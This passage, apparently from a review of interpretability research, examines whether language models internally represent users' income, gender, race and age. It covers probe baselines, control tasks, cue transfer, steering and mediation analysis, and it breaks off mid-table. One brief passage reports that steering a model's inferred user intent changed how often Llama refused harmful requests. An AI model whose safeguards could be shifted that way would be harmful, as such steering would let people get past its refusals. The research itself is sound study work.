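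This test has no reported baseline. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) reports that a classifier using word n-grams identified the gender of 89.3 percent of 3,084 users from the same Reddit collection. Comparing the probe with that classifier isn't fair, because the probe saw only five comments per user and had never trained on Reddit text. A fair baseline would be an n-gram classifier trained on the invented conversations and tested on the same five comments per user.

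### Probes that clear their floors

Floors aren't always high. For Othello, Garg built three descriptions of a game, each adding to the one before, and all three leave out which discs change colour. The simplest contains only the move number and the position of the square. The richest also records whether anyone has played on the square, which player did and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour.

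When the labels were black, white and empty, the richest description gave the right state for 80 percent of squares, and a linear probe of Othello-GPT did so for only 74 percent, for a U of −0.30. With the relative labels that Nanda and colleagues introduced ("mine" and "yours"), the description got 81 percent right and the linear probe 99 percent, for a U of 0.92. The probe's additional accuracy has to come from flips, which only the model had computed.

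U depends heavily on the choice of floor. The same black-and-white probe has a U of 0.33 when the floor is the simplest description, which gets 62 percent of squares right, and that looks like modest evidence of a world model. For user attributes, a floor that used only the topic of each conversation might similarly have made Chen and colleagues' probes look better.

Probes for truth outperform classifiers that use only the wording when researchers train them on one kind of statement and test them on another. Garg examined probes trained on statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and tested on negated statements about Spanish–English translation. An n-gram classifier scored 50 percent, which is chance, while the published probes scored 96 and 99 percent on two sizes of Llama-2.

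Transfer tests can also show that a probe has learned wording. In one test, classifiers trained only on statements that one number is larger than another had to judge statements that one number is smaller. Any pair of numbers that makes the first kind of statement true makes the second kind false. The n-gram classifier got every one of the new statements wrong. The probe of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 got 7 percent right, so it had learned nearly the same rule, and the probe of the 70-billion-parameter model got 55 percent right. Yet probes of both models transferred well to translations when the training data contained both kinds of comparison. The smaller model evidently had a more general direction for truth, but training on one kind of sentence didn't lead the probe to it. A probe for class trained on conversations full of obvious hints could miss a more general direction in the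 same way.

### Control tasks and conditional probing

Researchers had other ways of checking probes before Garg's. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned that a probe might be powerful enough to learn a task by itself, from any sufficiently detailed record of the text. They studied probes that identify a word's part of speech, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as tag 12, whatever the sentence. No language model could have learned these tags in training. Any accuracy on them must come from the probe memorising words. They defined

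selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the second could have learned almost any assignment of tags to words. When Hewitt and Liang cut its extra layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 and its accuracy on the real tags barely changed.

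Chen and colleagues used linear probes, which lowers this risk. A control task for their probes would need to assign random labels to something that recurs across conversations, as words recur across sentences, because a probe can't use a random label learned from one unique conversation to predict the label of another. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to design a control task around a suspected shortcut. Its probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a problem directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could make these predictions from position. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, and any accuracy that remains comes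 from position alone. For probes of user attributes, a researcher could shuffle the class labels among conversations on the same topic to find out how much of a probe's accuracy depends on topic.

A linear probe for a user attribute can be highly selective even if it reads only the user's wording. Activations preserve a lot of information about individual words, so a probe for class could give weights to "rent", "overtime" and "bus pass" and add them up. It would do well on class and badly on random labels, even if the model had never combined the three terms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property in question, which is too strong a conclusion for user attributes. Selectivity can show that a probe is too powerful, but showing that the text makes the attribute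 too easy to predict requires a floor, such as the accuracy of a classifier given only the words.

Subtracting the floor has a weakness of its own. Suppose n-grams identify the class of 96 users in 100. A probe of the activations identifies only 90, but these include the four that the n-grams miss. The plain difference is −6, which suggests that the model contributes nothing, although it contains exactly the information that the wording classifier lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solved this by giving the second probe both sources. For a baseline B and activations H, they measure

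performance on [B; H] − performance on [B; 0],

where the zeros fill the place of the missing activations. In the example, a probe that combined the two sources perfectly would identify all 100 users, for a gain of 4. Using this method on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, Hewitt and colleagues corrected an earlier impression that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Only the part already available from the word itself faded, and the part that depends on context lasted much longer.

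So the control probes' scores, though lower than the floor, don't prove that the activations add nothing to the wording. Garg applied conditional probing to Othello but not to users. In Othello, adding the activations changed accuracy by −0.001 for the black and white labels and by 0.18 for the relative labels. The method couldn't show much on Chen and colleagues' conversations, because an n-gram classifier is already right about 96.5 percent of the time on status, so the largest possible gain is about 3.5 points.

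A conditional gain also needs comparing with the headroom. Garg trained transformers to pool the results of simulated scientific studies that differed from each other by a hidden amount. On new data that revealed less about this amount, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The model recovered 95 percent of the headroom both times, so the smaller gain didn't mean that its representation had deteriorated. Real users reveal less about themselves than invented ones do. The lower accuracy in Chen and colleagues' user study could therefore reflect how little the 19 participants revealed when they wrote about parties, trips and exercise, rather than a fault in the model's representation of them.

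### Changing who writes the conversations

A better test for user attributes would reduce the accuracy achievable from wording alone. Garg did this by training the n-gram classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and testing it on Llama-2-Chat's. The classifier's accuracy was 0.90 for socioeconomic status (interval 0.87 to 0.92), 0.88 for age and 0.76 for gender. There is no figure for education because the released data include no Llama-2-Chat conversations about it.

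Garg concludes that the classifier had partly learned the style of the model that wrote the text. This fits the result for socioeconomic status, where a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scored 0.97. But for gender, a classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations scored only 0.77. Changing the generator made almost no difference for gender, and the men and women Llama-2-Chat invented seem to differ less in their wording than GPT-3.5's do.

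On this split, a probe could beat word counting by at most 10 points for status and 24 for gender. A score of 0.97 for status would give a U of 0.7, which would be good evidence that the activations contain information beyond the wording. If the probe's accuracy also fell to 0.90, it would have no advantage over counting words. No probe score exists for this split, because Chen and colleagues trained and tested their probes on both generators' conversations together.

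*Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models*, a 2026 workshop study, ran this kind of test on a different target. Its 903 prompts, all written by language models, asked for help with decisions in 15 high-stakes areas and mentioned someone's demographic group. Some prompts mentioned the group as an administrative detail, while others subtly suggested that it should affect the decision. The researchers tested linear probes on prompts from a different generator and measured how often a probe ranked a randomly chosen prompt of the second kind above one of the first, where 0.5 is chance. The probes scored 0.93 and a classifier using word counts scored 0.82, which gives a U of 0.61 with the ceiling set to 1. Classifiers using the output of other pretrained language models scored 0.71 to 0.72.

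This shows that probes can beat word counts across generators on text about demographic groups, but not that models represent their users. The probes detected how a prompt framed a group that it named explicitly, and a model could detect that framing without inferring anything about who wrote the prompt.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which abilities a request demands of the model. In 220 of its test requests, the wording suggests the wrong answer, which lowers the score a classifier can get from wording alone. On these requests, probes of the 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B were right 79 percent of the time, while classifiers using word counts, n-grams or sentence embeddings (summaries of a sentence's meaning from another language model) were right about 62 percent of the time. A similar test for probes of user attributes would include misleading messages like the earlier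 one from the laundromat's owner.

Both studies still used artificial text, and success on such text may not carry over to real conversations. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that probes trained on explicit, planted cues were nearly perfect on similar examples but failed to detect what a model inferred from natural conversations.

Even a probe that scores above an n-gram floor could do so because of vocabulary. An n-gram classifier has weights only for words in its training conversations. If none of them mentions a laundromat, it can't use that word, whereas the word appeared many times in Llama-2's training data. A probe could then identify the writer of the laundromat message as poor because the model links that one word to poverty, which would fit the surface reading. Garg's definition allows for this, since the headroom covers whatever a model adds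 "through knowledge from its training or through computation". Baselines built on other pretrained models help separate knowledge from computation, because those models were also trained on text about laundromats. In both 2026 studies the probes beat such baselines by 17 points or more, but they were not predicting the user's income, age or education.

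## Do different cues lead to the same internal attribute?

Someone who understands what it means to be short of money can recognise it from a job (cleaning offices at night), a car (fifteen years old, one door tied shut) or a phrase ("till payday"). If a model has such a concept, a probe trained to detect it from people's jobs should also detect it from their cars.

Such a test is inconclusive whether the probe succeeds or fails. The probe may fail on cars because the model infers nothing about income from them, or because the probe learned a direction specific to jobs even though the model had a more general one. It may succeed only because words for cheap cars and badly paid jobs tend to occur in similar text, which could lead the model to represent those words similarly no matter who uses them.

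### From "I'm poor" to "I work as a nanny"

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on users' explicit statements about themselves, the most obvious cue, and tested the probes on less obvious cues. The study used four open models: Magistral (French, 24 billion parameters), Qwen3 (Chinese, 14 billion), GPT-OSS (from OpenAI, 20 billion) and OLMo2 (from an American non-profit, 1 billion).

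Bouchaud and Ramaciotti built 2,500 messages in which users stated whether they were male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor. Each message also mentioned someone else with different attributes, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". A probe that merely responded to the word "rich" would misclassify this user as rich. An n-gram classifier could still get the right answer from the phrase "I'm poor", and they report no such baseline. They added 500 factual and programming questions that disclosed nothing about the user, and had GPT-5 translate a quarter of all the messages into ten other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, so that the probes would depend less on English words.

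The probes used the activations at the last token of each message. In the three larger models, they ranked a randomly chosen rich user above a randomly chosen poor one more than 98 percent of the time, and did equally well on gender and race. In OLMo2, the figure was above 92 percent. The probes also worked when users only implied an attribute ("as a father"), and they kept working for at least five turns after a user stated one. In one test message, a single father in construction says he can barely make rent and mentions a poor woman who paid off his son's lunch debt.

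The researchers then applied the same probes, without retraining them, to messages that mentioned only a name, a job or a preference. In Magistral, the gender probe separated common male first names from female ones 99 percent of the time, and the race probe did nearly as well with surnames from the US census. But a name is close to a label, and a model could link each name to a gender separately.

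Jobs are a better test, especially for class. The researchers took 50 occupations from official US statistics and wrote 25 messages for each. The table shows how closely the probes' ranking of the jobs matched the official figures, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Model | Gender estimate and share of women in the job | Class estimate and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
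| GPT-OSS | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Magistral | 0.79 | 0.43 |

A direction learned from "I'm a woman" transfers well to "I'm a nurse", but one learned from "I'm poor" transfers only weakly to badly paid jobs in two of the three models.

To test preferences and possessions as cues, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used survey ratings from *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019). In that survey, 398 Americans placed 59 items, such as steak, opera, tuxedos and SUVs, on scales from feminine to masculine, from White to African American, and from working class to upper class. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote ten messages per item ("I carry a backpack while I ride my skateboard") and checked whether the probes put pairs of items in the same order as the respondents had. Guessing would get half the pairs right. The probes on GPT-OSS matched the respondents' order for 80.3 percent of pairs on gender,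 80.3 percent on race and 68.3 percent on class. On class, they matched only 51.2 percent of pairs of clothes and 52.6 percent of pairs of music genres. They also scored users who mentioned an SUV as richer than users who mentioned a limousine.

Only GPT-OSS failed on clothes and music. Magistral's answers matched people's on more than 80 percent of pairs in both categories but on only 59 percent of pairs of jobs, while Qwen3 did worst on vehicles. These categories are small, and one misplaced music genre can cause disagreement on up to six pairs. Results are steadier when all the categories are pooled, with agreement of 68 to 74 percent for class in the four models and 80 to 90 percent for gender.

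All these messages were written for the experiment, and real conversations may be much harder. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, the F1 scores of the explicit-cue probes fell from about 0.99 to about 0.4 on natural conversations.

### Steering, and the text behind the associations

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also steered the models along the probes' directions while asking them to guess something else about the user. They generated 100 answers at each steering strength. Steering along the class direction switched where the models guessed the user lived between the South Bronx and Manhattan. The gender direction switched the user's guessed first name between Max and Luna, and the race direction switched the guessed country of the user's parents between France and Nigeria.

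So a direction learned from one kind of statement can affect a guess about a different fact. But each question offered two options that stood for the attribute. A direction that only made words associated with wealth more likely would also favour "Manhattan", even if it represented nothing about the user.

To find out where the associations come from, the researchers studied OLMo2, whose training text is public. They searched a random sample of 10 billion tokens for passages that mention particular jobs and sports, then had GPT-5 record the gender of the person doing the job or sport in about a thousand passages for each. The share of women in these passages correlated with OLMo2's gender estimates at 0.80 for jobs and 0.78 for sports. They found a similar pattern when they compared the other three models with Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The comparison covered only gender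 and can't show that the passages caused the estimates, but it fits the idea that the models learned how text portrays nurses and boxers.

### The same ranking from fixed word vectors

The survey of 59 items came from a study that had nothing to do with chatbots. Kozlowski and colleagues wanted to know whether fixed word vectors capture what objects signify in a culture. They built a class direction by averaging the differences between pairs of opposites:

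class direction = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ),

where p₁ is the vector for "rich" and q₁ the vector for "poor", p₂ and q₂ are those for "affluence" and "poverty", and so on through n pairs. The class score of any other word is the cosine of the angle between its vector and this direction. Training produces these scores through shared contexts. Whenever "banker" appears in the same surroundings as "affluent" or "moneyed", its vector moves slightly towards the rich end, while "nanny" moves the other way by sharing surroundings with "needy" and "destitute". Adding "affluence" to "hockey" and subtracting "poverty" gives a vector close to the one for "lacrosse".

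Across three sets of word vectors, the scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.53 to 0.58 for class and 0.76 to 0.90 for gender. Class was the weaker attribute here too, so the gap in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results may have little to do with how language models represent users. In the preprint, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) suggested several reasons for the weaker class results. The respondents disagreed more about class than about gender, and the writers of the texts may have too. "Rich" and "poor" may also capture class less precisely than "he" and "she" capture gender. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes have the same problem. They learned to separate rich from poor, but the survey asked about working class and upper class, and a plumber can earn more than a journalist and still count as working class.

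The preprint also gives results by category for word vectors trained on 100 billion words of news. The table compares these vectors with the four language models by the share of pairs that each ordered by class the same way people did. The two studies may have used slightly different sets of pairs.

| Category | Word vectors | GPT-OSS | Magistral | Qwen3 | OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 100% | 53% | 84% | 63% | 90% |
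| Sports | 96% | 71% | 71% | 71% | 61% |
| Vehicles | 94% | 89% | 89% | 56% | 72% |
| Food | 94% | 82% | 73% | 91% | 64% |
| Clothes | 93% | 51% | 83% | 63% | 61% |
| Names | 86% | 65% | 71% | 94% | 59% |
| Jobs | 53% | 78% | 59% | 70% | 72% |

In five of the seven categories, the fixed vectors agreed with people more often than any of the language models did. These vectors stay the same whoever is speaking, so they can't represent a user. Agreement with cultural associations therefore doesn't refute the surface reading. If a language model passed word associations along to the last token, a probe trained on "I'm poor" would also respond to "nanny". Jobs are the exception, and the language models may have learned something about them that the news vectors hadn't, such as what people in those jobs earn.

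Transfer between cues is evidence against the crudest form of the surface reading, in which nothing connects the phrases. In both the word vectors and the language models, jobs, cars and music share a common direction. But that direction may represent how upper-class a word is, rather than how much money this user has.

The messages about neighbours are more useful for telling these apart. Averaging the word vectors in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich" would give the same result as for "I'm rich, my neighbor is poor", but the probes assigned each description to the right person. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried this with neighbours and strangers whose class the message stated outright. A harder test would use only indirect cues, such as a user who takes the night bus past a neighbour's limousine. If the limousine made the probe rate the user as richer, the probe would be measuring the message's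 vocabulary.

The word vectors give another reason to doubt that class is a single attribute. Kozlowski and colleagues used American books from each decade of the twentieth century to build separate directions for affluence, education, cultivated taste, status and position as an owner or a worker. Education was only weakly linked with affluence in the 1900s, but by the 1990s it was more closely aligned with affluence than any other direction was. Owning a business rather than working for one had little connection with affluence throughout the century. Affluence was also slightly associated with femininity, although men earned and owned more. Perfume and jewels were among the words most closely associated with wealth. A probe trained on "rich" and "poor" could therefore miss a well-educated user with no money, and might treat a message about perfume as evidence of a high income.

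### Do the answers change in the same way?

Other researchers have compared models' answers when different cues point to the same group. If the cues all set one variable that shapes the answers, then a stated identity, a name and a conversation history should have similar effects.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, collected about 10.5 million responses from seven models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o mini. They used six kinds of cue for age, gender and race, but none for class. Four were a name or an explicit statement, each placed either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the hidden instructions that come before a conversation). The other two were earlier conversations written by either real people or a language model. The 1,666 questions covered health, law, salaries, politics and personal disputes.

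Responses under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, but most of that agreement probably comes from the questions rather than from a single internal variable. A model that recommends a doctor for chest pain but not for a paper cut will do so whatever it infers about the user, and this alone makes its answers correlate across cues.

Differences between groups are a better test, and they depended heavily on the cue. Weeber and colleagues tested 24 combinations of task and attribute. Explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 combinations, real conversation histories in 9, and names in the system prompt in 1. Another cue produced exactly the same set of differences in only two of the nine combinations where conversation histories had an effect. Older users received salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher, but only when the prompt stated their age.

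Weeber and colleagues conclude that models don't seem to connect a user's conversations, or even a name, to their internal representation of a stated identity. But the study measured only answers, and the counts of significant differences alone don't require that conclusion. A name might change the same internal variable as a statement, but by too little to produce a significant difference. On two of the tasks, however, the order of Black and White users' results with real conversations was the opposite of the order with explicit statements, which is harder to explain this way.

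In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau and colleagues put 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and legal rights to Llama 3.1, OLMo2 and GPT-5.2. To deal with the problem of the shared questions, they subtracted the answer to each question without a cue from the answer with one, then correlated these changes across questions.

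| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, conversation histories from different collections | 0.92 |
| Same race, name and explicit statement | 0.84 |
| Same race, conversation history and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

Different kinds of cues for the same race correlated at 0.66 on average. The kind of cue therefore mattered more than the race it suggested, which is the opposite of what a single variable for race would produce.

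Part of this pattern comes from the way the researchers introduced names, not from race. They added a note that was supposedly in the model's memory, such as "User name is Tyrone". Any such note can change an answer, whichever name it contains, and this raises the correlation between Black and White users. But the direction of the racial difference also changed with the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue led to better outcomes for Black users and another to better outcomes for White users, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The same was true of gender in eight of the nine. Tonneau and colleagues calculate that an audit using one kind of cue would get the direction of the racial difference wrong about a third of the time, if the direction found with most cues is taken as correct.

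Two cues that lead to different answers may still change the same internal variable, because training can teach a model to treat the same information differently depending on how it arrived. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked GPT-5 which of two jobs would suit the user "as a man" or "as a woman", and it refused more than 98 percent of the time. When they instead added a sport to its memory of the user, it answered, and its choice varied with whether the sport was associated with men or women. If GPT-5 has one variable for gender, a stated gender might change that variable more than a sport does but affect the answer less.

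### Cues the model misses

A cue can't change a variable if the model doesn't recognise what the cue implies. Tonneau and colleagues tested whether the models recognised the cues by asking them to guess the user's race from the same prompts. When Black users stated their race, GPT-5.2 recognised it 99 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 also nearly always did. But GPT-5.2 recognised Black users from only 10 percent of prompts in African American English and 9 to 36 percent of prompts with names, depending on the list of names used. Without any cue, Llama 3.1 and OLMo2 nearly always guessed "White", while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown".

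The researchers then tested whether the answers followed the race a cue was meant to suggest or the race the model had guessed. The guessed race significantly predicted the answers in seven of nine combinations, and the intended race did so in none. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, the guessed race was associated with a $1,239 difference and the intended race with a $238 difference.

This is some of the better evidence here for an internal estimate of the user, since it suggests that a cue affects the answers to the extent that the model infers the attribute from it. It would also explain why different cues had such different effects. But the models recognised Black users mainly when the users stated their race, so the prompts where a model guessed "Black" may mostly be those with an explicit statement. The guess could then predict the answers just because explicit statements affect answers more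 than other cues do.

Dialect can also change a model's answers without the model guessing the user's race. OLMo2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. The wording itself seems to have been responsible. A prompt's reading difficulty, measured by sentence and word length, predicted the answers in all nine combinations. In the laundromat message, short sentences and a lower-case "i" could likewise affect a model's advice without the model estimating the writer's income.

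People usually give several cues at once. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le combined cues about two attributes, such as race and age, in the same dialogue and asked five models to recommend films. They measured how far the cues moved the models' activations from those in a matching neutral dialogue. The change from both cues together was close to the sum of the changes from each cue alone. But the recommended films changed by 28 to 38 percent less than the corresponding sum for recommendations.

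This result fits a model that tracks race and age separately, with each adding its own direction to the activations. But activations that only recorded the words of the dialogue could add up in the same way. The experiment combined hints about different attributes, so it doesn't show whether two hints about the same attribute, such as a job and a car, change the same variable. The effect on the films may be smaller because a list of five titles has little room to reflect two identities.

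### Emojis and a change of user

Two small studies of Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, tracked how probe readings changed with the text, and they offer suggestive evidence at most. In the first, a researcher took 48 neutral messages about subjects such as travel and cooking and changed one feature at a time, producing 520 pairs. Relative to the effect of random edits, adding an emoji moved the gender probe more than any other kind of edit, including direct statements about the user. A single emoji changed the prediction in 15 percent of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Three larger models showed a similar general pattern of which edits moved which probes.

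Emojis, slang and statements therefore all affect the same probe reading. This would happen if different cues lead to one variable, but also if the probe only added up features of the wording. Emojis also changed the prediction of socioeconomic status in 25 percent of pairs, and it's hard to see what an emoji reveals about a person's income.

The gender readings look much like the sum of separate cues. The probe gave a neutral message a 94 percent chance of coming from a man, or 2.75 in log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). "As a dad of three" raised this to 5.5, and "as a mum of three" lowered it to 0, or 50 percent. The two phrases moved the reading equally far in opposite directions, as separate weights for "dad" and "mum" would. A reader with a concept of the user would conclude from "mum" that the writer was almost certainly a woman, even if they had strongly assumed otherwise.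 The probe may be a poor measure of what the model has inferred, but these readings are little evidence that the model has a concept of gender.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, the second study, the user changes partway through the conversation. The researcher trained an age probe on Chen and colleagues' invented conversations, then had Gemini write new ones with two messages from a person in one age group followed by three from a person in another. The users announced the change in 48 conversations and didn't in another 48. The probe switched to the new age group almost immediately when the change was announced, but otherwise took up to two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group.

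A simple tally of all the words so far would have changed more slowly, because the first user's words would still count. We would expect an immediate switch if the model registered that someone new was typing. But in the published example, the announcement identifies the new user as the child's mother, which is strong evidence of age, and a probe on the last token may give more weight to recent text. In the same study, mentions of dinosaurs and retirement were enough to move the readings. A useful control would be a message in which the child quotes the mother and then carries on typing. A variable for the user's age should stay at "child", while a reading based on recent words would move towards "adult".

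## Does the model use what it encodes about the user?

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* found that Llama-3.2-3B encoded the user's age, and that the age readings kept up well when a new user took over. But the model did poorly at acknowledging the user's age or acting on it.

A model's activations retain far more of a text than any one answer needs, so a probe can read an attribute that the model does not use. After the laundromat message, the activations will reflect the word "laundromat" whether the next question is about stains or teeth. Because laundromat use is correlated with income, a probe can predict income from those activations even if the model never does.

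Viegas (2024), who worked on Chen and colleagues' dashboard, asked in a talk whether a chatbot's output depends on "a world model or a word model". The talk's example was the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", which a probe for socioeconomic status classifies as coming from a wealthy user. If the chatbot then recommends an expensive hotel, it may have used an inference that the user is wealthy, or the name "Rolls-Royce" may have made luxury brands more likely by direct association. In the second case, the probe's classification is correct, but the recommendation doesn't depend on the model's encoding of the user's wealth.

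### Adding, removing and transplanting activations

Steering shows only that moving the activations along a direction can change the output. Without steering, the laundromat message may never move them far enough in that direction to do so.

Ablating the direction tests whether the behaviour depended on it, but a negative result is ambiguous. If the model still recommends a low-cost clinic for the laundromat user's toothache after the ablation, it may not have been using the direction, or it may also encode the same information somewhere the ablation missed.

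Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out where an effect passes. The researchers behind *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* ran each model on a dialogue with demographic cues and on a matching neutral dialogue. They then repeated the neutral run, but at one layer they replaced the activations at the last token with those from the cued run. They scored each layer by

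1 − D(patched, cued) / D(neutral, cued),

where D measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are. The score is 0 if the transplant changes nothing and 1 if the neutral run now predicts the same next token as the cued run.

A high score doesn't show which information caused the effect, because the transplanted activations encode the topic, tone and vocabulary of the cued dialogue along with anything the model inferred about the user. In the last layer, the score will be close to 1 whatever the activations encode, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from them alone.

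### How much of a cue's effect passes through the user model?

Causal mediation analysis puts these tests together. Let Y(x, m) be how often the model recommends a low-cost clinic after message x if a researcher fixes the suspected income variable at m. Let M(x) be the value the variable takes by itself after x. Then

total effect = Y(laundromat, M(laundromat)) − Y(neutral, M(neutral)),

indirect effect = Y(neutral, M(laundromat)) − Y(neutral, M(neutral)).

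Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model recommends the clinic 60 percent of the time after the laundromat message and 20 percent after a neutral one. If copying only the income variable from the laundromat run into the neutral run raises that 20 percent to 50, the indirect effect is 30 of the 40 percentage points separating the two messages. About three quarters of the cue's influence would then pass through the income variable, and the rest would reach the answer another way, perhaps through direct links between words.

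*What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) followed up the dashboard with a mediation analysis of several open chatbots. To test the link from text to representation, the researchers deleted single words from users' messages and measured how much a probe's reading changed. To test the link from representation to answer, they shifted the activations along the probe's direction while the chatbots answered 120 requests. The shift had the same effects on the answers as describing the user in the prompt.

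That match is useful evidence about what the direction means, because an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to have the same effect as a description of the user. But a description such as "the user is wealthy" also contains the word "wealthy", so both interventions could work by making luxury vocabulary more likely. Chen and colleagues call the analysis delicate because the cues are subtle and come with confounding variables.

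Evidence for both links also doesn't show what share of a cue's effect on the advice passes through the user model. If mentioning a laundromat shifts the reading only a tenth as far as the researchers' edits do, the user model could affect the advice and still explain little of the cue's effect. The poster that presents these results doesn't report this share.

### Writing the model's beliefs into a copy

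Researchers usually train probes on labels they supply themselves, such as the class of an invented user. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* takes the labels from the model instead, because a model may encode something false about a user and respond accordingly. The method, published in 2026, has three steps.

In the first, the researchers show the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's income is low, middle or high. They record the probability the model assigns to each option letter and average the results over different wordings and over rotations of the options, which keep any letter from having an advantage. They do this for gender, continent, education, income, politics and eight other attributes, including the user's emotional state and trust in AI.

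Next, they take the activations h at the last token of the conversation, before any question about the user, and compress them from 4,096 numbers to 128:

v = Ah.

Finally, they give the question to a second copy of the same model, which never sees the conversation. At one layer they add the compressed vector to the copy's activations:

h′ = h + Bv.

Training adjusts only the matrices A and B, to bring the copy's answers as close as possible to those of the model that read the conversation. Any information the copy has about the user must come through the 128 numbers. The researchers trained the matrices on about 50,000 texts, a mix of real chats and prompts designed to make models misbehave.

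They then used the result to steer the model. To change "male" to "female", they took the difference between the average vectors of users the model classified as male and those it classified as female, and added it through B. The flip rate is the share of multiple-choice answers that changed. The table compares this method with steering along the same kind of difference in the raw activations and with adding random vectors of the same size.

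| Model | Distilled vector | Raw activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

In Llama, the raw difference between two groups of users did little better than a random vector. That difference includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of conversations, such as their topics. Most of it apparently has little influence on the model's answers about the user, even though a probe could read it perfectly well.

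The learned matrix B accounts for much of the improvement. The researchers compared it with a random matrix that wrote the same 128 numbers into the model, and B did better for 85 of 86 pairs of values in Llama, 71 in OLMo and 62 in Qwen.

However, training selected B for its ability to change multiple-choice answers, which is also what the flip rate measures. A direction that changes these answers may not be one the model uses in ordinary conversation. To test this, researchers could remove the directions in B from a model that has read such a conversation and check whether its answers about the user get much worse.

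The 128 numbers may also hold something less refined than beliefs, such as a rough record of the conversation's vocabulary. The 13 attributes have 44 possible values in total, and the probabilities for each attribute add up to one, so 31 numbers would specify all the answers. That leaves plenty of room for such a record. The copy could receive the equivalent of "laundromat, payday, early shift" and infer "low income" only when asked.

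Some examples used open-ended requests instead of multiple-choice questions. Changing the encoded income to a lower one shifted travel recommendations towards cheaper options, and other edits changed the main character of a story or the choice of a film. Changing the user's inferred intent also affected how often Llama refused harmful requests. These examples are better evidence of a user model than the flip rates, because none of these requests is a question about what the user is like.

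The researchers also compared the user vectors across the three models. After centring, the geometry of the vectors was similar in all three, with scores of 0.73 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Shuffled data scored 0.01. Part of this similarity could come from the texts, because all three models read the same conversations. Models that represented only the topics would also place conversations about cooking close together.

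### When changing one attribute moves the others

Steering one attribute in Llama also changed 37 percent of the answers about the other twelve. This could be a defect of the method or a sign of understanding. Someone who learns that a stranger went to university should raise their estimate of the stranger's income, and a model with properly linked concepts would do the same. But if education and income merely overlap in the activations, steering one will change the model's answers about the other whether or not the evidence supports it.

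The 37 percent is an average over all the other attributes, so it fits both explanations. The size of each change would be more informative. Suppose the model guesses "high income" for 30 percent of the users it considers graduates and for 10 percent of the rest. Switching education to "university" should then change the income answer for roughly 20 percent of users, and 60 percent would be far too many.

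Researchers could also state the user's income in the conversation. If the conversation says that the user earns £20,000, the model doesn't need to infer income from a degree, so steering education should not change its answer about income. If the answer still changed, the two attributes would be entangled in the model.

The results suggest that some attributes are entangled. The directions for harmless rather than hostile intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and a conversational manner were nearly the same, with an average cosine of 0.91 (1 would mean identical directions). Plenty of people distrust chatbots and mean no harm, yet steering the model's representation of such a user towards "trusting" would also move it towards "harmless". This may be partly because more than half of the training texts were adversarial prompts, in which hostility and bad intent tend to occur together.

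### Probes for stated cues fail on real conversations

The same study compared probes trained on attributes the user states with probes trained on attributes the model infers. To train the first kind, the researchers put a statement about the user before an unrelated task. For example, one user mentions having little money and then asks why people must file tax returns. To train the second kind, they used natural conversations and the model's multiple-choice answers. They tested each kind of probe on both kinds of text. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the attributes' values, where chance is about 0.34.

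| Model | Trained on statements, tested on statements | Trained on statements, tested on conversations | Trained on beliefs, tested on statements | Trained on beliefs, tested on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
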